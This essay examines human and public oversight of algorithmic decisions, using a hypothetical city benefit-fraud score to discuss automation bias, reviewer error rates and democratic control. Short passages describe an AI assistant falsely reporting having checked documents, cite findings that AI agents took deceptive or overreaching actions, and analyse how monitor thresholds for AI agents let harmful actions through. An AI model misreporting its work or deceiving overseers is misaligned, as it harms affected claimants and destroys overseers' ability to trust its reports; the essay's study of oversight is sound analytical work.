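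In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of how developers test language models, arguing that average scores conceal cases where values conflict, where affected groups disagree or where the model lacks information it needs. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts and four models, they judged that only 13.7% of responses handled such difficulties properly. The pilot is small and depends on their own view of proper handling, but their argument about averages holds without it. So does their conclusion that unresolved disagreements should go to accountable institutions, because no scoring method can determine whose values should prevail.

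### When the two come apart

Suppose the fraud score works as its developer intended. It accurately predicts which applications investigators would find fraudulent, and it is no less accurate for people who have moved house. The city then uses the score to hold payments without involving a caseworker, though no legislation permits this. This may well breach Article 22 of the GDPR, but evaluating the model would not reveal the problem. Even if the law did permit it, residents might not want a machine to stop anyone's rent money. Retraining the model would resolve neither objection, because both concern how the city uses the score.

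An AI system can also pass policy oversight and still have a technical fault. Suppose claimants' groups ask for an AI assistant that reads and summarises applicants' documents so that caseworkers can pay people sooner. The council approves it and the city's lawyers find no problem, but the assistant sometimes reports that it has checked a payslip it never opened. This is a realistic worry because METR found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to complete them or appear to. A caseworker who reads a fluent summary has little reason to suspect a problem. The council's approval does not prevent this fault, but a monitor that compares each summary with the record of opened files could catch it.

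### A human limit common to both

Both kinds of oversight often end with a person deciding whether to accept a machine's output. People are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether simple aids help people judge answers from a language model they know is usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers and came from a field unfamiliar to most participants: contract law, evidence law, medicine, or Lojban, a constructed language.

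In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked to the model about them and then answered again. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model's own direct answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although an exploratory analysis found that it helped on questions where the model was wrong.

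The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each read answers to 48 questions from OpenAI's GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate for each question, which the model had written to help them check its answer. Those with the lists scored 73% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without checking it.

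The research also made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer. A caseworker could make the same mistake with a flagged file if she confirms that the applicant's income and bank details are correct and then trusts the score more, although the error in the score came from the address.

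These results come from old models and simple aids, and experts thought that only about 40% of the points on the model's lists were likely to help. Better aids may do more, as debate did for Carro and colleagues. Still, the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and knowing that the model made mistakes was not enough for these participants.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they had information the model lacked. A caseworker who only rereads the data behind the score is therefore unlikely to improve on it much, but might do so after telephoning the claimant.

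### Who sets a monitor's threshold

Nobody can supervise large numbers of AI agents by reading everything they do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people see at most about one in a million of all records. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that when METR investigated how AI agents had acted together during an evaluation, its three investigators had six days on site and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR (2026) called "often-unreliable" in its August account.

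Monitors make human review possible at this scale, but somebody has to decide how suspicious an action must look before a person sees it. Suppose the city's document assistant takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. With a low threshold, the monitor flags 400 actions, including 18 of the harmful ones, while with a high threshold it flags 50, including 10 of the harmful ones. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each of the 400 flags, or almost ten minutes for each of the 50. The low threshold shows her more of the harmful actions, but she may be too rushed to recognise them.

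*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem with a simulated reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then deteriorates. The simulation can't predict how quickly a city's own staff will tire, but it is a good reason to choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors and setting a maximum load for each one. When the flags exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff. The AI Act requires neither the tests nor a maximum load.

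Engineers can measure a monitor's mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises having people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Misses are hard to find when harm is rare. With the low threshold, two harmful actions remain among the 9,600 that the monitor did not flag, and a random sample of 100 has about a 2% chance of including either. The claimant whose payslip the assistant misread is more likely to discover the mistake than a reviewer checking such a sample.

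Even perfect measurements would not determine the right threshold. The high threshold saves the agency staff time, but the monitor misses eight more actions, and claimants bear the harm. The engineer has no special authority to make that trade-off for claimants, and the agency has an interest in choosing the high threshold. Developers of the most advanced models face similar choices and mostly make them themselves. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) notes that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to formalise requirements. Pistillo and colleagues add that senior people in the companies still make decisions such as whether to release a model. They want governments to set a minimum standard for disclosing how much review and decision-making companies have handed over to AI.

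*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine human rules with technical monitoring. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve each action, the secretary would save her little work. She therefore sets rules in advance, including when it must refer a message to her, and later inspects its records and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues argue that this arrangement is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. The arrangement works only if the secretary follows the rules and keeps records that people can understand, both of which depend on its provider.

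The proposal also gives a role to people the agent affects. If the secretary turns away a student who needs supervision, the student can demand an answer from the head of the group, even if nobody can work out why the agent did it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control, and that affected people need recognised standing and resources before they can contest anything. The student's right to an answer also begins only after the agent has acted, and it does not give the student a say in writing the rules.

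## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Laws on human oversight assume that a reviewer can tell when a machine is wrong. Green compared that assumption with the research and concluded that people mostly cannot. He also argued that requiring oversight anyway does harm, because it makes faulty systems look safe and shifts the blame for their mistakes to front-line staff. Later experiments support much of this, but in some of them reviewers did far better than he expected.

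### Green's review of 41 policies

Green sorted his 41 documents by what they require of people. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concern American tools that score risk in criminal justice or child welfare. The other seven require "meaningful" human input.

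He considers the restrictions on solely automated decisions the weakest, partly because a nominal reviewer is enough to avoid them. They also change nothing in the most controversial fields, such as criminal justice and child protection, where an official usually makes the final decision already.

Human discretion changes decisions, but often for the worse. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted the system too much. They believed matches from live facial recognition three times as often as the matches were correct.

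The documents that ask for meaningful input do not define it, but they generally expect reviewers to understand the system, consider all relevant information and be free to disagree. Green replies that judges are already free to disagree and often do so badly. He adds that explaining an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training.

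Part of Green's explanation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine. This argument is strong when the reviewer and the machine use the same evidence, but weaker when the reviewer can find information the machine lacks. Green leaves open how much oversight could improve, and he mentions one evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

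### How a careful reviewer can add errors

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes, but she can also overturn outputs that were right. Suppose a system makes N decisions, each with two possible outcomes, and gets a share e of them wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. The number of errors left is then

N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

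The first part counts the machine's errors that the caseworker missed, and the second counts the errors she introduced. In an example with invented figures, the score is wrong on 5% of the city's 10,000 applications, which makes 500 errors without review. If the caseworker corrects 40% of these, 300 remain. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 285 errors, for a total of 585. The city ends up with 85 more errors than if nobody had checked, even though she left 97% of the correct outputs alone.

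Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils, which means that ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Put another way, d/f must be greater than (1 − e)/e. With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the caseworker has to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. If she overturns 3% of the right ones, she must correct more than 57% of the wrong ones. The same caseworker gets very different results with a better or a worse machine:

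| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review (d = 40%, f = 3%) | Share of errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 357 | Impossible |
| 5% | 500 | 585 | 57% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 | 12% |

With the most accurate machine, even a caseworker who caught every error would do more harm than good, because she would make 297 correct outputs wrong while fixing 100. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues that shows a similar pattern. People and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI outperformed people and improved it where the AI did not.

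The formula counts all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. In the first example the caseworker removes 200 errors and adds 285, so her work is worthwhile if each error she removes does at least 1.43 times as much harm as each one she adds. A city might reasonably accept that trade if she mostly releases rent money that the machine would have wrongly held, and her own mistakes mostly let small overpayments through. But the city would have to know which errors she makes, and a count of her overrides does not show that.

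### An experiment with hiring and banking staff

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 through an investment, and chose how much to repay.

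The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would add well or repay well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, hiring and banking professionals from the two countries (1,411 in total) each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of them, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from the fair AI and 477 had recommendations from the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

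Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those using the fair AI still favoured Germans but showed no preference for women. Those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one, so their oversight did not filter out its bias.

Obedience to the AI does not explain this. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the generic AI's weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. A company that looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the AI would have concluded that they were judging independently.

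The EDPS cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question how independent the officers' judgment was. But, as with the risk tool in Durham, a high rate of agreement could come from careful officers or careless ones.

The experiment is a limited test of oversight. The professionals could not interview anyone or ask for references, so they had no information that the AI lacked. They also earned money by choosing applicants who performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Their main role was to make business decisions, and preventing discrimination was secondary, if it was part of the role at all. The same is true of many hiring managers, though. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants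 put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

The Commission's own researchers reached a conclusion close to Green's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that deals with both human and machine bias, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

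### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Measurements are better in medicine, because researchers can often establish the correct diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 scans for a torn knee ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break in between. With the AI, they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), the clinician had given the right answer without the AI but switched to the AI's wrong answer.

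That percentage is a share of a small number of errors, so it does not show that the whole arrangement fails. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it, because the AI's advice corrected them 833 times and misled them 132 times. The study's counts also imply that the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians using the AI did better than either did alone. Clinicians avoided about two-thirds of the AI's errors and replaced fewer than 1% of its correct answers with wrong ones. The ratio of those two rates is roughly 100, and under the formula they needed only about 10 to break even.

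The clinicians worked in favourable conditions for catching the AI's errors. They saw each patient's medical history beside the scan and a figure for how reliable each AI diagnosis was, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes beforehand. The study did not test which of these helped. The clinicians were also poor judges of their own susceptibility, as all of them denied in interviews afterwards that the AI had misled them.

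Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever its output fell in a range where it was more likely to mislead people than to correct them. They estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, suggests that hiding doubtful outputs helps when people outperform the model, but that showing every output is better when the model outperforms people.

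Other clinicians did worse in an experiment described in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. Doctors received AI advice with either a local explanation, which clarifies a particular answer, or a global one, which describes how the system generally behaves. When the advice was right, doctors were accurate 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

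If these figures are rough values for d and f, doctors given local explanations would reduce errors only when the AI was wrong more than about 23% of the time, and doctors given global explanations only when it was wrong more than about 36% of the time. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a system with such a high error rate. The estimate is crude because the cases an AI gets wrong may also be hard for doctors, but it shows that such reviewers would be a weak safeguard for a reasonably accurate AI.

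AI again improved accuracy and agreement when clinicians graded knee arthritis, but RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* also reports automation bias in about a third of the inaccurate gradings that followed a wrong AI suggestion. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who spent hours researching GPT-4's answers ended up about as accurate as the model, so they must have rejected roughly as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

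The goal in all these settings is for reviewers to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation, which *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls trust calibration. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not achieve this, because a caseworker who becomes suspicious of every score will correct more of the wrong ones but also overturn more of the right ones.

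### Evidence from child protection

Some of the best evidence against Green comes from social workers. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Staff see the score and decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. They don't have to follow the score.

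In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared workers' screening decisions with those their algorithmic tool would have made alone. The tool would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using it screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

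The county then supplied a corrected dataset, and the same researchers repeated their calculations. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) put the gap at 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for workers using it, so the main finding held. But the tool alone, which was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis, was 2 points less accurate in the second, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

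The workers prevented the tool from widening the racial gap, but they and the tool together did little to narrow the gap that already existed. In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool's introduction and 7.1 points afterwards. The workers' achievement appears larger because it is measured against a hypothetical county that investigates every child the tool rates as high-risk, which Allegheny never did.

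A randomised trial in another American county provides stronger evidence that such a tool can help. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied 4,681 cases. For a random selection of reported families, teams of social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on past child-welfare records. The teams did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in the selected families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

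The workers investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so obeying the score does not explain this result. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool saved them the work of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the current allegation and recent changes at home, neither of which the score covered. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases.

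The trial randomised access to the tool, so it measured how much the algorithm helped people. For oversight, the more important question is how much people improved on the algorithm's decisions. Grimon and Mills could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. They estimate that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone, in both efficiency and fairness. The estimate is careful, but it is weaker evidence than the drop in injuries.

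The knee scans and the child-protection trial together make Green's general claim look too strong. Reviewers improved on the machine when they had information it lacked, and in the child-protection trial they also discussed each case in a team of about five. The city's caseworker has neither advantage if she works alone and sees only the data behind the score. Green's pessimism about oversight in general is therefore harder to defend than his demand that an agency produce evidence for its own form of oversight before adopting an algorithm.

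### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green's other charge is that oversight policies make bad systems acceptable. His main example is *Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if a score can change a sentence, its quality needs more scrutiny than a warning to judges can provide.

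Wilson and colleagues call the commercial version of this reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They advise asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. A vendor that sold the city its fraud score with the promise that "a caseworker reviews every case" would fail that test unless it could show how often caseworkers correct wrong scores and how often they replace right scores with wrong ones.

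When such a system fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. M. C. Elish called this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person in it absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers who had used it. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed.

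The same chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers plainly should have investigated further, but more careful review would not have made the system good. Out of 100 matches, about 96 would point to the wrong person, and a detective who recognised nine in ten of these errors would still leave around ten innocent people under suspicion. A system can therefore be unfit for use even when human review is well past the break-even point.

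The design of the work can also affect who gets blamed. AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) reports research suggesting that jurors judge a radiologist's responsibility for a missed diagnosis partly by whether the radiologist reviewed the images once or twice when using AI. Hospitals normally set such procedures, so a doctor's legal exposure may depend on the hospital's choice.

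### What effective oversight would take

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the fullest answer to Green in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions. Langer and Sterz later presented a shorter version of the list at Dagstuhl. The EDPS based its 2025 guidance on the same framework, and the cases in that guidance show what happens when one condition is not met.

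*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. On paper, advisers had full power to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

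*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Training, expertise and clear explanations can improve it, while time pressure and automation bias reduce it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner.

*Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. She was at fault, but investigators also criticised Uber for a design that did too little to keep her watching the road.

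*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax data with the incomes that benefit recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without a proper check. Sterz and colleagues warn of a similar conflict when the person who uses an AI system to make decisions also oversees it, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Accountability does not always help, because an overseer who must write a report after each override may let a wrong output stand to avoid justifying herself.

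The EDPS also suggests that overseers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, or that two people assess a case independently. At airports, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. A benefits agency could similarly plant wrong scores in its files, which would keep caseworkers alert and measure d. To measure f, the agency would need a second person to recheck a sample of the correct outputs that caseworkers had overturned. With both figures and an estimate of the machine's error rate, it could calculate whether its caseworkers were reducing errors.

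These proposals answer part of Green's first claim. They shift the question from whether people can oversee algorithms to what a particular overseer lacks, which is more useful, and they explain why the knee-scan clinicians succeeded where the Polish advisers could not. But defining effective oversight does not show that agencies can achieve it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this varies with context. Many of the remedies are also poorly tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that those reviews generally recommended remedies for bias or presented them as design principles without assessing how well they work, although some individual experiments do test them.

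Most of the conditions also lie outside the overseer's control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers make the job more motivating and satisfying, which could encourage fitting intentions. But a more satisfying interface will not help a caseworker whose manager judges staff by how many files they close. The EDPS recognises this and places most duties on the organisation, including providing stable working conditions, enough time for review and protection from reprisals for overriding the system. It also insists that oversight cannot make up for a defective system and that organisations should not use operators as scapegoats. Green largely agrees with the EDPS about blame.

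Neither the four conditions nor the EDPS's measures answer Green's objection about legitimacy. He argues that even perfect reviewers would not prevent the harm done by an algorithm that violates rights or expands surveillance, and that their success would make the algorithm harder to oppose. Suppose the city plants wrong scores in its caseworker's files, and she catches nearly all of them while rarely overturning a correct one. The council could then defend the fraud score as properly supervised. Claimants who object to the city scoring them at all would find their case harder to argue, and the caseworker has no authority to decide whether the city should score them.

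## The case for public oversight, and the objections

Green's two-stage procedure, a written justification followed by public review, is meant to settle whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. It covers only high-stakes decisions, which would presumably include stopping a family's rent money.

### Justification, then approval

In the first stage, the agency has to justify using an algorithm in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

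An algorithm can largely make a decision that needs little discretion, provided the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, where only one of those two conditions holds, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. The fraud score is a mixed case at best. Guessing which applications investigators will find fraudulent is a pure prediction problem, which may suit an algorithm. But before anyone holds a payment, somebody should weigh the chance of fraud against how the family will manage without the money.

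The agency must then test its staff and the machine together. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople because that is quick, and then with practitioners. The city would give its caseworkers case files whose outcomes it already knows, and adopt the score only if they decided better with it than without. It would also need a plan for monitoring the caseworkers afterward, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

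In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for the public, or a body that answers to the public, to approve it. For cities, Green points to an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires a department to report on a surveillance technology before using it. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he suggests notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone and explains how it responded to them in the final rule.

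These procedures give outsiders different powers. Cambridge's councillors can refuse approval. Under notice and comment, the agency still decides, although courts often check whether it responded to the comments. Only the Cambridge procedure really fits the principle that an agency may not use an algorithm without outside approval, and even there residents can only try to persuade the councillors.

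The written justification is useful in either case because it puts the agency's leaders on record. If the fraud score fails, they have to explain why they adopted it and will find it harder to blame a caseworker who missed an error.

### Institutionalised distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) agrees that public bodies should test their overseers, but warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty. People agree that oversight should prevent injuries, but they disagree about what makes a fraud score fair, so there is no agreed standard for testing whether caseworkers keep it fair.

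In his own proposal, Laux designs the role of overseers on the assumption that they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust democratic government because distrust is built into it. Elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who misbehave. Laux applies this idea both to people who influence a decision as it is made, such as a caseworker, and to people who correct it afterwards, such as an auditor. He sets out six principles.

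*Justification* means showing, with evidence, that overseers are competent and that their incentives don't interfere with their oversight. For example, the city might test whether giving caseworkers a target for closed files makes them miss more errors.

*Periodical mandates* limit how long an outside overseer serves. An auditor who hopes the agency will hire her again has a reason to be lenient. Rotation removes that reason, but it also replaces her just as she has learned how the system works, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

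*Collective decisions* make it harder for one bad overseer to do damage, which is one reason for having twelve jurors. A varied group may also judge better than an individual because its members' errors can cancel out. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but Laux argues that a third would be needed for errors to cancel out much. Groups can also polarise or amplify their members' mistakes, so their voting rules matter.

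*Limited competence of institutions* uses "competence" in the legal sense of power. No overseer should be able to accumulate too much power, and bodies with similar technical skill should check one another. For instance, an office that certified the fraud score should not also hear appeals against it.

*Justiciability and accountability* let affected people take failures of oversight to a court or an appeal body. Laux also considers making negligent overseers liable for damage.

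*Transparency* here concerns the oversight itself. The public should be able to find out whether a human's involvement is real, whether the overseers rely on AI themselves, and how well they performed in tests.

The six principles draw more on democracy's methods for restraining officials than on its methods for involving citizens, so a city could adopt all six without putting any claimants on a panel. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent.

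### People's councils

In *Towards an antifascist AI*, McQuillan starts with the people whom machines classify and proposes people's councils that would put the perspective of marginalised groups at the core of AI practice. These would be local assemblies, modelled on ancient Athens, in which everyone has an equal say. Councils with similar concerns, such as borders or social care, could join together through deputies whom they can recall.

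One reason for such councils is that some disputes about algorithms have no technical answer. An example is the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case. Its vendor, Northpointe, called it fair because white and Black defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Among those who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. When groups have different rates of re-arrest, an imperfect score cannot meet both standards without giving up something else.

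The fraud score would have the same problem. Suppose 60 of the city's 9,000 settled applicants and 40 of its 1,000 recent movers are committing fraud. In each group, the score flags half of those committing fraud, and half of the people it flags are guilty. The score is fair by Northpointe's standard, but it flags 30 of the 8,940 honest settled applicants (0.3%) and 20 of the 960 honest movers (2.1%), so an honest mover is about six times as likely to be flagged. The city could reduce the gap by flagging fewer movers, but it would then miss more of the fraud among them, and no calculation can determine which outcome is worse.

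Similar councils have existed in other fields. Users of mental health services set up patients' councils so that hospitals would consider their accounts alongside those of psychiatrists. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer, drew up a plan for the company to make heat pumps and wind turbines instead of weapons. Many of their ideas later became mainstream, but the managers rejected the plan and the stewards could not make them adopt it. A people's council without legal powers would also be unable to enforce its proposals.

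### Three arguments for involving affected people

Three main arguments support involving affected people, as UNESCO recommends, and they justify different arrangements.

One argument for public oversight is that affected people know of harms that officials do not see. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. McQuillan appeals to standpoint theory, which holds that social disadvantage can give people an analytical advantage. A claimant whose payment has stopped knows that she moved in March and that her landlord won't wait for the rent. She would still need the agency's data or a claimants' group to see a wider pattern.

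This argument alone does not justify giving her any power. As Fung points out, if people take part only because they know where a policy hurts them, they need only complain. The argument justifies a larger role where officials and residents have to solve a problem together. From 1994, Chicago's police held open meetings with residents in each of the city's 280 police beats. Residents could watch a park or a drug house more often than a few officers could, and see whether a new tactic worked. Fung argues that purely advisory meetings would have been ineffective, because residents and officers learned by acting on their plans and revising them.

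Another argument is that people subject to power should have a say in how it is used, whether or not they know anything that officials don't. For the fraud score, this matters most in setting the threshold and choosing between the two standards of fairness. Claimants have some say already because they elect the council, but, as Fung notes, elections reveal little about voters' views on issues that arise between elections or cut across party lines. Few people choose a councillor for her views on fraud thresholds, and some claimants may not have a vote at all. The argument also applies to taxpayers, who fund the benefits and lose money to fraud, so it supports giving claimants a share in the decision rather than full control.

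The remaining argument is that overseers should not depend on the body they oversee. The caseworker depends on the agency for her wages, but claimants also depend on it for their income, and a panel member might hesitate to criticise the office that will decide her next application. The agency could also choose agreeable members. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, reported that some American mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them. A claimants' panel would therefore need somebody other than the agency to appoint its members and protect them from reprisals.

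A good complaints office could address much of the argument from knowledge, and a court or an inspectorate could provide independence. Only the argument about having a say requires affected people to take part in the decision itself.

### Objections and replies

Few claimants could audit a statistical model. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that public deliberation works only if participants can engage thoughtfully, and they want education at every level to develop that ability. That education would take years, but many questions about a fraud score are not technical. Claimants do not need to know how to program to judge whether a false alarm is worse than a missed fraud. People without formal training can also contribute to technical work that draws on what they know. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, cite a project in which such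 contributors helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

A panel needs an adviser it can trust when a question is technical. Arnstein describes a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six small playgrounds in a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white. Black representatives noticed that the city had planned four for the white area and only two for theirs. An official replied with a long explanation about land and costs. Most residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that fairer options were affordable. The residents had found the problem themselves but had nobody to help them question the official's answer.

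Volunteers are often unrepresentative, since people who come to open meetings tend to be wealthier and better educated than those who don't, and to have stronger views. Fung considers random selection the best guarantee of a representative group, although organisers can also recruit people who rarely attend. For the fraud score, the city would have to select at random from benefit claimants rather than from all residents, because if one resident in twenty claims benefits, a random panel of twenty residents would have only one claimant on average.

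The subject of the meeting also affects who comes. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, residents' assemblies began to set priorities for the city's capital spending after a change of government in 1989. Poorer residents were more likely to take part than richer ones, because much of the money was for things they lacked, such as sewers and housing. Claimants may likewise be more willing than other residents to attend a meeting about held payments.

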